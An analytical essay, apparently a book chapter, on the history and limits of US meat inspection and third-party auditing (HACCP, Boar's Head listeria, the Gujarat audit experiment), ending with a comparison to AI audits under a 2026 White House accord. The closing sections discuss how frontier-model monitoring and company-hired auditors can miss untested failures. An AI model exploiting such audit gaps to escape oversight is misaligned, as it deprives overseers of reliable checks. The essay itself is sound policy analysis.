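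The large packers sold this beef through branch houses, which were local depots with cold storage and their own sales staff. *Public Policy Toward "The Greatest Trust in the World"* (Aduddell and Cain, 1981) cites figures showing that the five largest packers had 77 branch houses in 1890 and 591 in 1900. Some small packers would have lost their out-of-state customers to this network after 1906 whatever Congress did, and two counts taken four years apart are not enough to separate the network's effect from the law's.

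### Three to five cents a pound

Newman also reports an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, or about a quarter of the total. The estimate appears to come from the same 1910 testimony, in which McCarthy called the sanitary rules "one of the direct contributing causes of the high cost of meat".

The estimate of three cents a pound is hard to believe. At that rate, a hog that yielded 200 pounds of pork would have cost $6 more. Inspected plants slaughtered 35.1 million hogs in fiscal 1908, so the law would have cost about $211 million a year on pork alone. By comparison, Armour, Swift and Morris valued their combined company at $550 million when they planned to merge in 1902.

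It is hard to see where so much money could have gone. The Treasury paid the inspectors. Condemning one carcass in 200 adds about half a percent to the cost of the rest, or less than a tenth of a cent on meat at 16 cents a pound. That leaves the cost of altering and running the plants, which would have had to average more than $250,000 per plant every year. An average of $20,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, would have added less than a quarter of a cent per pound of pork.

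If the large packers raised their prices because they had fewer competitors, the extra money should have appeared as profit, but Armour's profits rose by only about three percentage points of its net worth between 1906 and 1910. The same increase on the proposed merger's entire $550 million would be $16.5 million.

The estimate may have been right for a few small packers who had to rebuild, since they had little meat to spread the expense over, but it is probably at least several times too high as a national average. Meat was expensive in March 1910, but the hog shortage that fiscal year is a more obvious reason than rules that had been in force for over three years.

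### Profits and market share

Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of net worth in 1906 to over 9 percent in 1910 and 20 percent in 1917. Newman treats this as evidence that the law enriched the large packers. But 1906 was the year of the scandal, so almost any later year looks good by comparison, and 1917 was a war year. In 1921, under the same law, Armour lost 15 percent. Armour's profits also don't show whether small packers did worse, and Newman gives no comparable figures for them.

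His figures for market share are more useful. The large packers accounted for 60 percent of federally inspected slaughter in 1908 and 69 percent in 1919. Aduddell and Cain caution that wartime conditions artificially raised the major packers' share in the government's data from this period, so the 1919 figure is probably inflated. By 1929 the share had fallen to 58 percent, slightly below its 1908 level. Newman attributes the decline to the depression of 1920 and 1921, refrigerated trucks that let companies slaughter nearer the farm, and grocery stores that bought directly from small packers. Any advantage the law gave the large packers was small enough for trucks and grocers to outweigh.

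The largest packers had stronger advantages than any they gained from inspection. The top five had 946 branch houses by 1910 and 1,120 by 1917, and at the end of the war they owned 92 percent of the refrigerator cars that carried meat. Even with a clean plant and free inspection, a small packer in Ohio still needed a way to get chilled beef to Boston.

The capture view therefore holds only in a weaker form. The 1906 act probably pushed some small packers out of interstate trade, perhaps a few hundred, but the evidence does not support the claims that it drove out two-thirds of them or raised meat prices by a quarter. Supporters of inspection can fairly claim that a credible certificate reopened foreign markets, but they cannot show that the stamp brought American shoppers back, because it is unclear how many had left or for how long.

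## Whether the stamp meant that the meat was safe

The mark of inspection could certify only what inspectors were able to find. For most of the twentieth century, that meant what they could see, feel or smell, such as a swollen gland, an abscess in a liver, dung on a carcass or meat that had begun to rot. Inspectors cannot detect Salmonella or the dangerous strains of *E. coli* this way, because these bacteria live in the guts of animals that look healthy, get onto the meat during skinning and gutting, and do not change how it looks or smells.

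In The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Safer Meat and Poultry Require Updated Slaughter Inspection Practices*, Sandra Eskin argues that the system suited the hazards of its time. Inspectors could use their senses to detect tuberculosis and brucellosis, both of which people can catch from livestock. Eskin also lists trichinosis, but finding the parasite that causes it took a microscope. Inspectors cannot use their senses to detect today's main hazards, which are salmonella, campylobacter and the strains of *E. coli* that produce Shiga toxin, a poison that can destroy the kidneys.

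### What the Bureau achieved

The Bureau did well against the diseases it could find. Olmstead credits it with ridding the country of seven livestock diseases between 1892 and 1943, and estimates that by the 1940s it had saved hundreds of thousands of American lives. That number depends on how much human tuberculosis came from cattle, which is disputed, but even a fraction of it would be a large achievement. Olmstead criticizes economists who describe the food laws of the period as a gift to industry, pointing to the people who would otherwise have died of bovine tuberculosis.

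Work on farms, rather than the stamp, deserves most of the credit. Between 1917 and 1940, veterinarians gave cattle about 232 million tuberculin tests. Packinghouse inspectors could detect the disease only after it had caused lesions, and for decades they passed most of the meat from tuberculous cattle after trimming. Governments banned the sale of all such meat only later, when incomes had risen and the disease had become less common. The standard for meat fit to eat evidently depended partly on how much meat the country could afford to throw away.

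Salmonella is named after Daniel Salmon, the Bureau's first chief, and Olmstead ranks its discovery among the Bureau's main scientific achievements. The Bureau therefore knew about the bacterium before the 1906 act, but its inspectors had no practical way to look for it on a carcass.

### Whether the words on the stamp were misleading

In June 1971 the American Public Health Association asked the Secretary of Agriculture to put a warning on all raw meat and poultry. Its draft included the sentence "Despite careful government inspection, some disease-producing organisms may be present." The Department refused, replying that many other foods also carried salmonella, that consumers already knew raw meat was not sterile, and that it would be better to teach people how to handle food. The Association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on the case in *American Public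 Health Association v. Butz* (1974).

The Association complained that the words "Inspected and passed" gave buyers a false sense of security unless the label also explained the risk. It did not ask for better inspection. It accepted that nobody could examine every chicken under a microscope when one inspector might examine more than 10,000 birds a day, which leaves less than three seconds per bird in an eight-hour shift.

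The court ruled against it by two votes to one. The law told inspectors to stamp any meat that was not "adulterated". A harmful substance that no one had added made meat adulterated only if there was enough of it to "ordinarily" injure health. Proper cooking kills salmonella, and the majority wrote that American cooks "normally are not ignorant or stupid". The court therefore concluded that meat with salmonella was not adulterated, that the stamp on it was true, and that the Secretary could choose education over warnings.

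Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented. He thought that whether a label misleads depends on what buyers take it to mean, not on what Congress intended, and that the case needed a trial to find out how buyers understood the label. He cited a government survey in which 39 percent of people believed that inspectors checked meat and poultry for salmonella, and only 26 percent knew what salmonella was. More than two million Americans a year caught it, according to a study for the Department.

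The majority's use of "ordinarily" is defensible, because two million cases, some of them from eggs and other foods, are few compared with the number of times Americans ate meat in a year. Robinson had the stronger argument about the label, since a large minority of the public thought the stamp covered something it did not. The survey does not establish that these people cooked their chicken less carefully as a result, and a trial might have produced evidence on that.

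### The hamburgers of 1993

In early 1993, customers of the fast-food chain Jack in the Box fell ill after eating undercooked hamburgers that contained *E. coli* O157:H7, a strain that produces Shiga toxin. Darin Detwiler, a former adviser to the USDA on meat inspection, writes in Food Safety Magazine (2014) that the outbreak sent over 500 people to the hospital and killed three small children. His figures are not an official count, and the hospital figure may include people who were ill but never admitted.

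The following year the USDA required safe-handling instructions on packages of raw meat. The Association had asked for something similar twenty years earlier in *Butz*, and twenty-three years earlier in its first letter. Detwiler has found that many people react with disbelief when he tells them that the label exists, so the Department's doubts about warnings in the 1970s had some basis.

In 1994 the USDA also classed *E. coli* O157:H7 in raw ground beef as an adulterant, which made it illegal to sell ground beef with any detectable amount. The legal definition of "adulterated" had not changed since *Butz*, but the argument about careful cooks was much weaker for a bacterium in hamburgers, which many Americans eat pink. Ground beef could still lawfully contain salmonella, and the stamp looked the same as before.

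### HACCP, with ground beef as the example

In 1996 the USDA required every meat and poultry plant to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Open Casebook's *Prevention, Inspection, and Risk* traces the method to the food company Pillsbury and to NASA, which needed safe food for space flights. Pillsbury later used it outside the space program after problems with its baby food, and in 1985 the National Academy of Sciences recommended that government agencies require it.

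Under HACCP, each plant identifies and controls its own hazards, and the government checks the system. Each plant writes its own plan. A plant that grinds beef trimmings from several slaughterhouses, for example, might proceed as follows.

1. The plant lists what could make the beef dangerous at each stage. Trimmings may arrive with *E. coli* on them, bacteria multiply if the meat gets warm, and the grinder may shed bits of metal.
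2. It picks the stages where it can prevent or reduce each hazard, called critical control points. Here they are the receiving dock, the cold room and a metal detector after the grinder.
3. It sets a limit for each point. For example, every load must come with a negative *E. coli* test, and the meat must stay at or below 40 degrees Fahrenheit.
4. A worker takes the measurements at fixed times.
5. If the meat gets too warm, the plant holds it back, decides whether to cook or destroy it, and repairs whatever went wrong.
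6. Managers verify that the system works by checking the thermometers, reviewing the measurements and testing some of the beef.
7. The plant keeps records of all this for the government inspector.

The weak point in this example is the receiving dock. Grinding does not kill bacteria, and it spreads any on the surface of one piece of meat through the whole batch. The USDA acknowledged in the 1996 rule that grinders could not use the treatments slaughterhouses apply to whole carcasses and might have to demand cleaner meat from suppliers.

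To check the plants' own plans, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that now runs meat inspection, tested finished meat for salmonella. *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Dept. of Agriculture* (2001), a federal appeals court ruling from the Fifth Circuit, explains how the tests worked. FSIS based the passing mark for each product on how common salmonella was nationally. For ground beef, no more than 7.5 percent of samples, or about one in 13, could be positive. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and the plant would have to stop selling. The mark reflected ordinary practice in the industry, not a level that anybody had found to be harmless.

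### Supreme Beef

FSIS began testing Supreme Beef, a Texas meat grinder, for salmonella in November 1998. The company failed the first series of tests, with salmonella in 47 percent of samples, and the second, the next spring, with 20.8 percent. Supreme objected that its own tests on parallel samples showed only 7.5 percent, but FSIS rejected the appeal. By October 1999 Supreme was failing a third series, and FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors. The company sued on the day FSIS planned to withdraw them. Its beef had carried the stamp throughout almost a year of testing.

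The company blamed the trimmings it bought, which the USDA did not dispute, and the court decided the case on this point. The law treats meat as adulterated if a plant prepares it in "insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The court reasoned that "rendered" refers to a change for the worse inside the plant, so the USDA could not use this clause to control bacteria that came in with the raw meat. FSIS had tested only the meat that went out, so it could not tell a dirty plant from a clean one with contaminated supplies.

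The USDA also argued that a grinder spreads salmonella from infected meat to clean meat. The court answered, citing *Butz*, that salmonella does not make raw meat injurious to health, so spreading it could not make the meat adulterated. It struck down the salmonella standard.

The first argument is a fair criticism of the test, and FSIS might have answered part of it by sampling the trimmings as well as the finished beef. The second makes legal sense but poor sense for public health, because a grinder that mixes one contaminated batch into clean meat will sell more contaminated hamburgers. The court did not forbid salmonella testing itself, and it noted that the USDA could still require a plant to treat meat in ways that reduce bacteria.

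The government thus kept the power that had frightened packers in 1906, to close a plant by withdrawing inspectors, but could no longer use it merely because a plant's meat failed the salmonella standard. (The ruling did Supreme little good, since the company was already in liquidation.)

### How much HACCP improved matters

Between the first and second series, the share of contaminated samples at Supreme fell by more than half, but it was still nearly three times the highest share allowed to pass. The company's new measures, better trimmings or luck may have caused the drop.

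FSIS offers broader evidence on listeria, a bacterium that grows even in a refrigerator and is particularly dangerous in food that people eat without cooking. For over twenty years, a federal rule has required plants that make such food to choose among three ways to control listeria. In its *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), FSIS credits this rule and related measures with a significant decline in how often listeria turns up in the products it regulates. In fiscal 2023, about 28 of some 15,000 routine samples were positive. That is encouraging, but the agency is judging its own rule, and the figures measure contaminated food, not illness. Better equipment and companies' fear of lawsuits may also have helped. Separating the rule's effect from theirs would require comparing plants that came under the rule at different times.

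### Liverwurst from Jarratt, Virginia

The review concerned the worst recent failure. Between May and November 2024, 61 people in 19 states, with a median age of 78, caught the same strain of listeria from deli meat. Sixty of them went to the hospital, and ten died. Investigators traced the strain to liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and announced in September that it would close the plant indefinitely.

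This was partly a failure to detect bacteria. FSIS had sampled the plant's products every month, its highest routine frequency, without discovering the problem. Monthly samples may have been too few. If a share *p* of the product is contaminated and the samples are independent, the chance that 12 monthly samples all come from uncontaminated product is (1 − *p*)¹².

| Share of product contaminated | Chance that 12 samples all miss it |
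|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |

So a plant could contaminate one package in 20 and still be more likely than not to pass a year of federal sampling. Even during the outbreak, FSIS investigators took 81 samples at Jarratt in two days, 20 of them from products, and found only one positive. It came from a pallet jack, a trolley that workers moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. State laboratories in Maryland and New York found the outbreak strain in the liverwurst itself.

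But inspectors had seen much of the trouble at Jarratt. They were state employees working under federal rules, and they recorded 69 violations between August 1, 2023, and August 2, 2024, according to Meat+Poultry. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* says their reports described liquid dripping from ceilings and meat residue on walls and equipment. FSIS says a fan had blown condensation directly onto products. In the fall of 2022, inspectors had already noted live beetles in a hallway and food residue on the floor of the liverwurst room, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

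The plant kept operating because inspectors treated each violation as a separate event. In one record reproduced by Marler Blog (2024), an inspector found scraps of meat on a steel table and a bagging machine in the packaging department. Workers cleaned them again, and the inspector noted that no product was affected. Cleaning again was a reasonable response to one dirty table, but inadequate if tables were dirty week after week. FSIS concedes that inspectors need better training and tools to recognize when repeated violations are signs of a deeper problem. Without figures for similar plants, it is hard to know how unusual Jarratt's sixty-nine violations were.

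Fortune (2025) reported in January that members of Congress were criticizing the USDA for not taking stronger action, and that the Justice Department was considering criminal charges. The USDA had the power to stop production by suspending inspection. It did so for the liverwurst line on July 25, 2024, the day Maryland confirmed listeria in an unopened package, and for the whole plant four days later.

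FSIS has since told inspectors to check every week for warning signs such as leaks and cracked floors. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that inspectors will also test more surfaces, taking four swabs each time they collect a product sample, two from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that do not. Despite that headline, the program is for plants that produce ready-to-eat food, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*. FSIS plans to phase it in between January and March 2027, after a pilot whose results it had not published by mid-October 2026. Listeria settles in cracks and drains, so swabs should find it more often than product tests do, provided that inspectors swab the right places.

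### Salmonella in poultry

The law was clear about the liverwurst, because any listeria in ready-to-eat meat makes it adulterated. For raw chicken, the question in *Butz* is still open. A 2021 opinion piece in Food Safety News argued that no court had prevented the USDA from acting against salmonella. That is largely right. *Supreme Beef* stopped the USDA from limiting bacteria that do not count as adulterants, but the agency could try to reclassify salmonella, as it had reclassified *E. coli* O157:H7. The obstacle was the court's view in *Butz* that ordinary cooks make the meat safe. That view rests partly on how people behave, so new evidence could change it.

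FSIS began with breaded stuffed chicken, which people often undercook because the breading makes it look ready to eat. FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (May 2024) declared such chicken adulterated if it contained at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one living bacterium) of salmonella per gram. In August 2024, FSIS proposed limits for raw chicken carcasses, chicken parts, and ground chicken and turkey, based on both the amount and the type of salmonella. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the threshold as 10 units per gram.

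FSIS withdrew the August proposal on April 25, 2025, under a new administration. It had received 7,089 comments, most of them from organized letter-writing campaigns, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). The main disputes were over the agency's legal authority, the science behind the limits, and the cost to small growers and processors. In a notice to the trade, FSIS (2025) wrote that it still wanted to reduce illness and would consider whether to update its existing salmonella standards.

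The rule for breaded chicken survived, but FSIS has twice postponed the testing needed to enforce it. *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (FSIS, 2025) gives no new starting date and attributes the delay to false positives. The agency's test has a 75 percent chance of reporting a violation when a sample contains 0.9 units per gram, just under the limit, and a 40 percent chance at 0.5 units.

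These error rates are serious for a company that could lose a batch of legal chicken, but they matter less to the person eating it, since chicken that wrongly fails still contains salmonella. Buyers would care more about the opposite error, in which chicken above the limit passes, but the notice gives no figure for it. Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) challenged the delay. According to Food Safety Magazine, it asked FSIS to publish the data behind a commercial test that the agency had earlier called accurate at this limit.

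The agency's next step was a voluntary pilot, announced in June 2026. Participating poultry plants can measure salmonella at several stages of production or add control points for it to their HACCP plans, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Plants that measure throughout production may ask to do less of the sampling otherwise required. The pilot could give FSIS better data, but it does not limit how much salmonella can be in the poultry a plant sells. In August, sustainable farming advocates warned that the strains most likely to cause serious illness were becoming more common in poultry and more resistant to antibiotics, according to SEJ's *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry* (2026).

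### When the hazard moves outside the inspection

In late 2026, the USDA's mark can still appear on raw chicken that carries salmonella. The mark is legally truthful because the law does not consider the chicken adulterated. But a shopper who sees the mark on chicken, ground beef and liverwurst cannot tell from it that the law treats bacteria differently in each.

The success of inspection contributed to this gap. As the government brought tuberculosis and other visible diseases under control, more of the remaining hazards were ones that inspectors could not see. Public trust in the stamp need not fall when this happens, because people with food poisoning often fall ill days after the meal and may never learn which food caused it. The 1974 survey suggests that many people wrongly assumed the stamp covered salmonella.

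An AI audit could have the same weakness if it consists mainly of tests for known failures. An auditor can check whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, or how often it invents facts. Passing those tests is little evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for, and those are mostly what will remain once a company fixes whatever the tests cover. A law on AI audits would therefore need to give somebody the authority to add new hazards to the tests quickly. The USDA did this for *E. coli* O157:H7 only after children had died, and has yet to do so for salmonella on ordinary raw chicken.

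## Whether it matters who employs and pays the inspector

The state inspectors at the Boar's Head plant risked little by recording the dirt they saw, while an auditor who needed the plant's business the next year might have described it more mildly.

A meat packer has no say in who inspects its plant. The government hires, assigns and pays the inspectors, though plants reimburse it for overtime. Roosevelt's fee on each animal would have made packers pay for inspection, but the government would still have chosen the inspectors. Most other foods come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose inspectors visit far less often. A 2011 law requires the agency to inspect high-risk American food plants at least once every three years and the rest at least once every five. Many supermarkets and food manufacturers want more assurance than that, so they require suppliers to pass a third-party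 audit, usually every year. The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### What private certifiers can do well

Private certifiers can move faster than a government. A supermarket can demand a salmonella test in its next contract, while the USDA has spent years failing to limit salmonella in raw chicken. An auditing company can also hire specialists at market salaries and send them to a supplier abroad without waiting for a treaty. If several auditors compete, buyers who know which ones are strict can favor them.

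In *Kosher* (2013), Timothy Lytton, a law professor at Georgia State University, tells the best success story. Kosher food is a credence good, since buyers cannot tell from a steak how the animal was slaughtered. In the early twentieth century, the American kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud, price-fixing, racketeering and murder. Businesses often paid their supervisors directly. Independent agencies such as the Orthodox Union gradually replaced this arrangement with common standards and trained staff. By the time Lytton wrote, more than 300 agencies certified food for over 12 million American buyers, of whom only 8 percent were religious Jews.

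In kosher certification, the food company chooses and pays the agency, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other private audits. Lytton argues that the system succeeds because a lax agency would lose more than it gained. The agency pays the supervisor, so he can report a problem without risking his wages. The agencies also depend on one another. A certified cookie contains flour, oil and flavorings that other agencies have certified. If one agency gets a bad reputation, the others can refuse ingredients it has certified, and its clients then have trouble selling to other kosher manufacturers. Observant customers are few, but they know the rules, recognize the agencies' symbols and complain. Many supervisors also regard the work as a religious duty.

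No one has measured how much non-kosher food gets past the agencies, and laboratory tests couldn't detect many of the violations. The main evidence that the agencies succeed is that the most demanding customers trust them. That is decent evidence, since those customers know a lot and could shop elsewhere, but it doesn't carry over easily to food safety, because hardly any shopper knows who audited a jar of peanut butter.

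### Peanuts and cantaloupes

In March 2008 Eugene Hatfield, an auditor from a private body, the American Institute of Baking, visited the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated its food safety "superior". The peanut company paid for the visit. Moss and Martin (2009) reported in the *New York Times* article *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* that he had less than a day and that the company knew he was coming. His expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts could readily carry salmonella.

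That winter, salmonella in the company's products sickened at least 714 people in 46 states, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said infection may have contributed to nine deaths. The company's president, Stewart Parnell, later received a 28-year prison sentence for his part in knowingly selling contaminated products. An honest auditor might have missed contamination that the managers were hiding. Georgia's public inspectors, who checked the plant for the FDA, did little better and found only minor problems. But Nestlé had sent its own auditors to two of Parnell's plants, in 2002 and 2006, and refused to buy both times. Its auditors were private, as Hatfield was, but they worked for the buyer, which would suffer if they were wrong.

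Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, hired the auditing company Primus Labs, which sent a subcontractor, Bio Food Safety. On July 25, 2011, the auditor gave the farm's packing house 96 percent and a "superior" rating. The first known victim of a listeria outbreak fell ill six days later. By the CDC's count, 147 people were infected and 33 died. The farm had begun washing its melons without chlorine that season, on secondhand equipment built for potatoes. The auditor noted on the audit's first page that the wash contained no antimicrobial but deducted no points for it, according to a 2012 investigation by staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. FDA investigators swabbed the packing house and found listeria in 13 of 39 samples.

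Two disasters cannot show how often private audits fail, because audits that lead a plant to fix a problem rarely make the news. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supplied global brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. The study adjusted for many differences between factories, but those that paid may still have been better run. Separating the effect of payment from the quality of the factory requires an experiment.

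### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. Since the system began in 1996, each plant had chosen and paid its own auditor. It could also fire the auditor after a year, according to *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*, a summary from the IGC, an economic research center.

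The regulators, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that audit reports under the old system were unreliable, even though its rules were strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

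Competition had made matters worse. Plants that wanted only a report had no reason to pay for an accurate one, so auditors competed to supply reports cheaply. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

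The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. By J-PAL's count, the researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
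3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these rechecks showed them to be.

Near the end, the agencies also made unannounced rechecks at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

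Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59 percent did. The new system cut the share of audits with a false reading by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, which implies that about 6 percent still had one.

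Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference persisted when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The same people reported more truthfully when a client could no longer replace them for doing so, so the new system had not succeeded merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

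Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed or prove that payment by the audited firm is what corrupts an audit. The rechecks may account for much of the effect. If a fifth of readings were rechecked and every recheck exposed a false reading, an auditor who invented five readings would have a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of escaping detection, and one who invented ten would have an 11 percent chance. In practice, a single mismatch proves little because a plant's emissions change from week to week, but a pattern of mismatches would be hard to explain away. Duflo and colleagues also find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year helped.

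The researchers caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries, and an Indian dye works is very different from an American cannery. But under the old Gujarat system, as at Blakely and Jensen Farms, the company being audited hired and paid the auditor. In Gujarat, the usual remedies of licensing, rotation and threatened penalties had failed under that arrangement.

### Inspectors on the public payroll

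The obvious alternative is to send more government inspectors, which the same four economists also tested. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that doubling the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat improved compliance only slightly, so public employment was not enough to make the extra visits useful. The economists attribute this to the visits being random, whereas inspectors left to themselves already went to the plants they suspected were the worst.

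People have long complained that American meat plants have too few inspectors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that FSIS had not had a full staff of veterinarians for a decade. Veterinarians can usually earn more treating pets, and in more pleasant surroundings. When a post stays empty, colleagues cover several plants or work longer shifts, but the stamp on the meat doesn't show that the plant was short of inspectors.

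A government salary doesn't protect inspectors from pressure either. A plant's managers are around them all day, and stopping the line costs the company money by the minute. The penalties for repeated violations have often been mild. In 2013 the USDA's inspector general examined enforcement at 616 hog slaughter plants, where inspectors had written 44,128 violation records in four fiscal years. FSIS had suspended inspection at only 28 of them, although some plants had repeatedly let feces stay on carcasses. The Boar's Head plant also kept running despite its inspectors' repeated reports.

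Inspectors can also miss what happens when they are out of the room. In 2008 the Humane Society released undercover video of workers at the Hallmark/Westland plant in California using forklifts and electric prods on cows too weak to stand. Federal inspectors worked at the plant but had not stopped this treatment. The company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest meat recall in U.S. history.

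Public inspectors can be too few, too lenient or in the wrong place, but they have no reason to fear that a packer will replace them with someone more agreeable. The auditors in Gujarat had reason to fear being replaced that way every year.

### When the plant's own workers sort the carcasses

Since the late 1990s, the USDA has moved part of the killing-floor examination from federal inspectors to company employees. In the newer system, plant workers first remove the animals and parts that look unfit, and fewer federal inspectors check what remains. The USDA assigns the other inspectors to tasks such as taking samples and checking sanitation.

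The first version was a pilot program that let federal inspectors watch plant workers examine carcasses. The inspectors' union sued, and in 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the law required inspectors to examine carcasses themselves. The court wrote that inspectors under the pilot would be "inspecting people not carcasses". The USDA put an inspector back at the end of each line, and the same court accepted that arrangement in 2002. FSIS offered the system to all chicken and turkey plants in 2014 and to hog plants in 2019.

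A good argument for the change is that bruises and broken wings look bad but make nobody ill, and a trained federal inspector who spends the day on them is not testing for salmonella. Companies also have their own reasons to remove ugly birds. In 2011 FSIS compared 20 chicken plants in the pilot with 64 traditional ones and found that the pilot plants had fewer problems with fecal contamination and did at least as well on salmonella. It later predicted that the poultry program would prevent nearly 5,000 illnesses a year.

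But the plants in the pilot had volunteered, and they may have been better run to begin with. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2013 that the USDA had not thoroughly evaluated its pilots, and that the five hog plants in the program were too few to represent the industry. More worrying, the inspector general reported that year that three of the ten hog plants with the most violation records were in the pilot, and that one of these had more than any other plant in the country. More records could also mean that the inspectors had more time to look. In affidavits published in 2015, inspectors at pilot hog plants said that company sorters had too little training and that managers discouraged them from slowing the line.

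A chicken plant in the new system may also run 140 birds a minute past a single federal inspector, which leaves 0.43 seconds for each. Nobody can examine a chicken in that time, so the inspector mostly checks that the plant's sorting is working. The 2019 rule removed the speed limit for hog plants in the new system, but in 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down that change because the USDA had ignored the danger to workers.

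The USDA then allowed faster lines through temporary waivers, which it extended in March 2025 while it prepared permanent rules. In February 2026 it proposed to raise the chicken limit to 175 birds a minute, or one every 0.34 seconds, and to remove the limit again for hog plants in the new system. Under both changes, the sorters would still depend on the company. A sorter who condemns too many carcasses costs the employer money, as did an auditor in Gujarat who reported a high reading. The federal inspector behind the sorter acts as a check somewhat like the rechecks in Gujarat, but a faster line makes that check less useful.

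### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its frontier models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all three and receives their reports.

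The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", and the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. It also quotes Trump as saying it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. This is the usual argument for private expertise, and it has some force because few governments employ many people who could test a frontier model.

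At a meeting on December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force added deadlines. Each company is to hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

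The wording makes it fairly clear that each company chooses its own auditor. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company will "partner with" an auditor, and the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the word "hire". A company that hires an auditor normally pays it and can dismiss it, so the entries marked "presumably" below are inferred from that practice.

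| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat rate | Presumably the company |
| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Who can dismiss the auditor | The plant, after a year | Not the plant | Presumably the company |
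| Independent rechecks | None that were routine | 20 percent of readings | None announced |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | None announced |
| Penalty for a bad result | Fine or closure | Fine or closure | None announced |

The announced terms include none of the four Gujarat changes. In one respect the accord is weaker than even Gujarat's old system, under which the regulator received every report and could close a plant. Neither the accord's four layers nor the December commitments mention publishing the auditors' findings or giving them to the government.

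The board committee is the main safeguard. If its members are independent of management, and if they rather than the executives choose the auditor, an engineer who dislikes a finding cannot simply have the auditor replaced. Publicly traded American companies already handle financial audits roughly this way. But directors are still responsible for the company's value, and a finding that delays a major model could be expensive.

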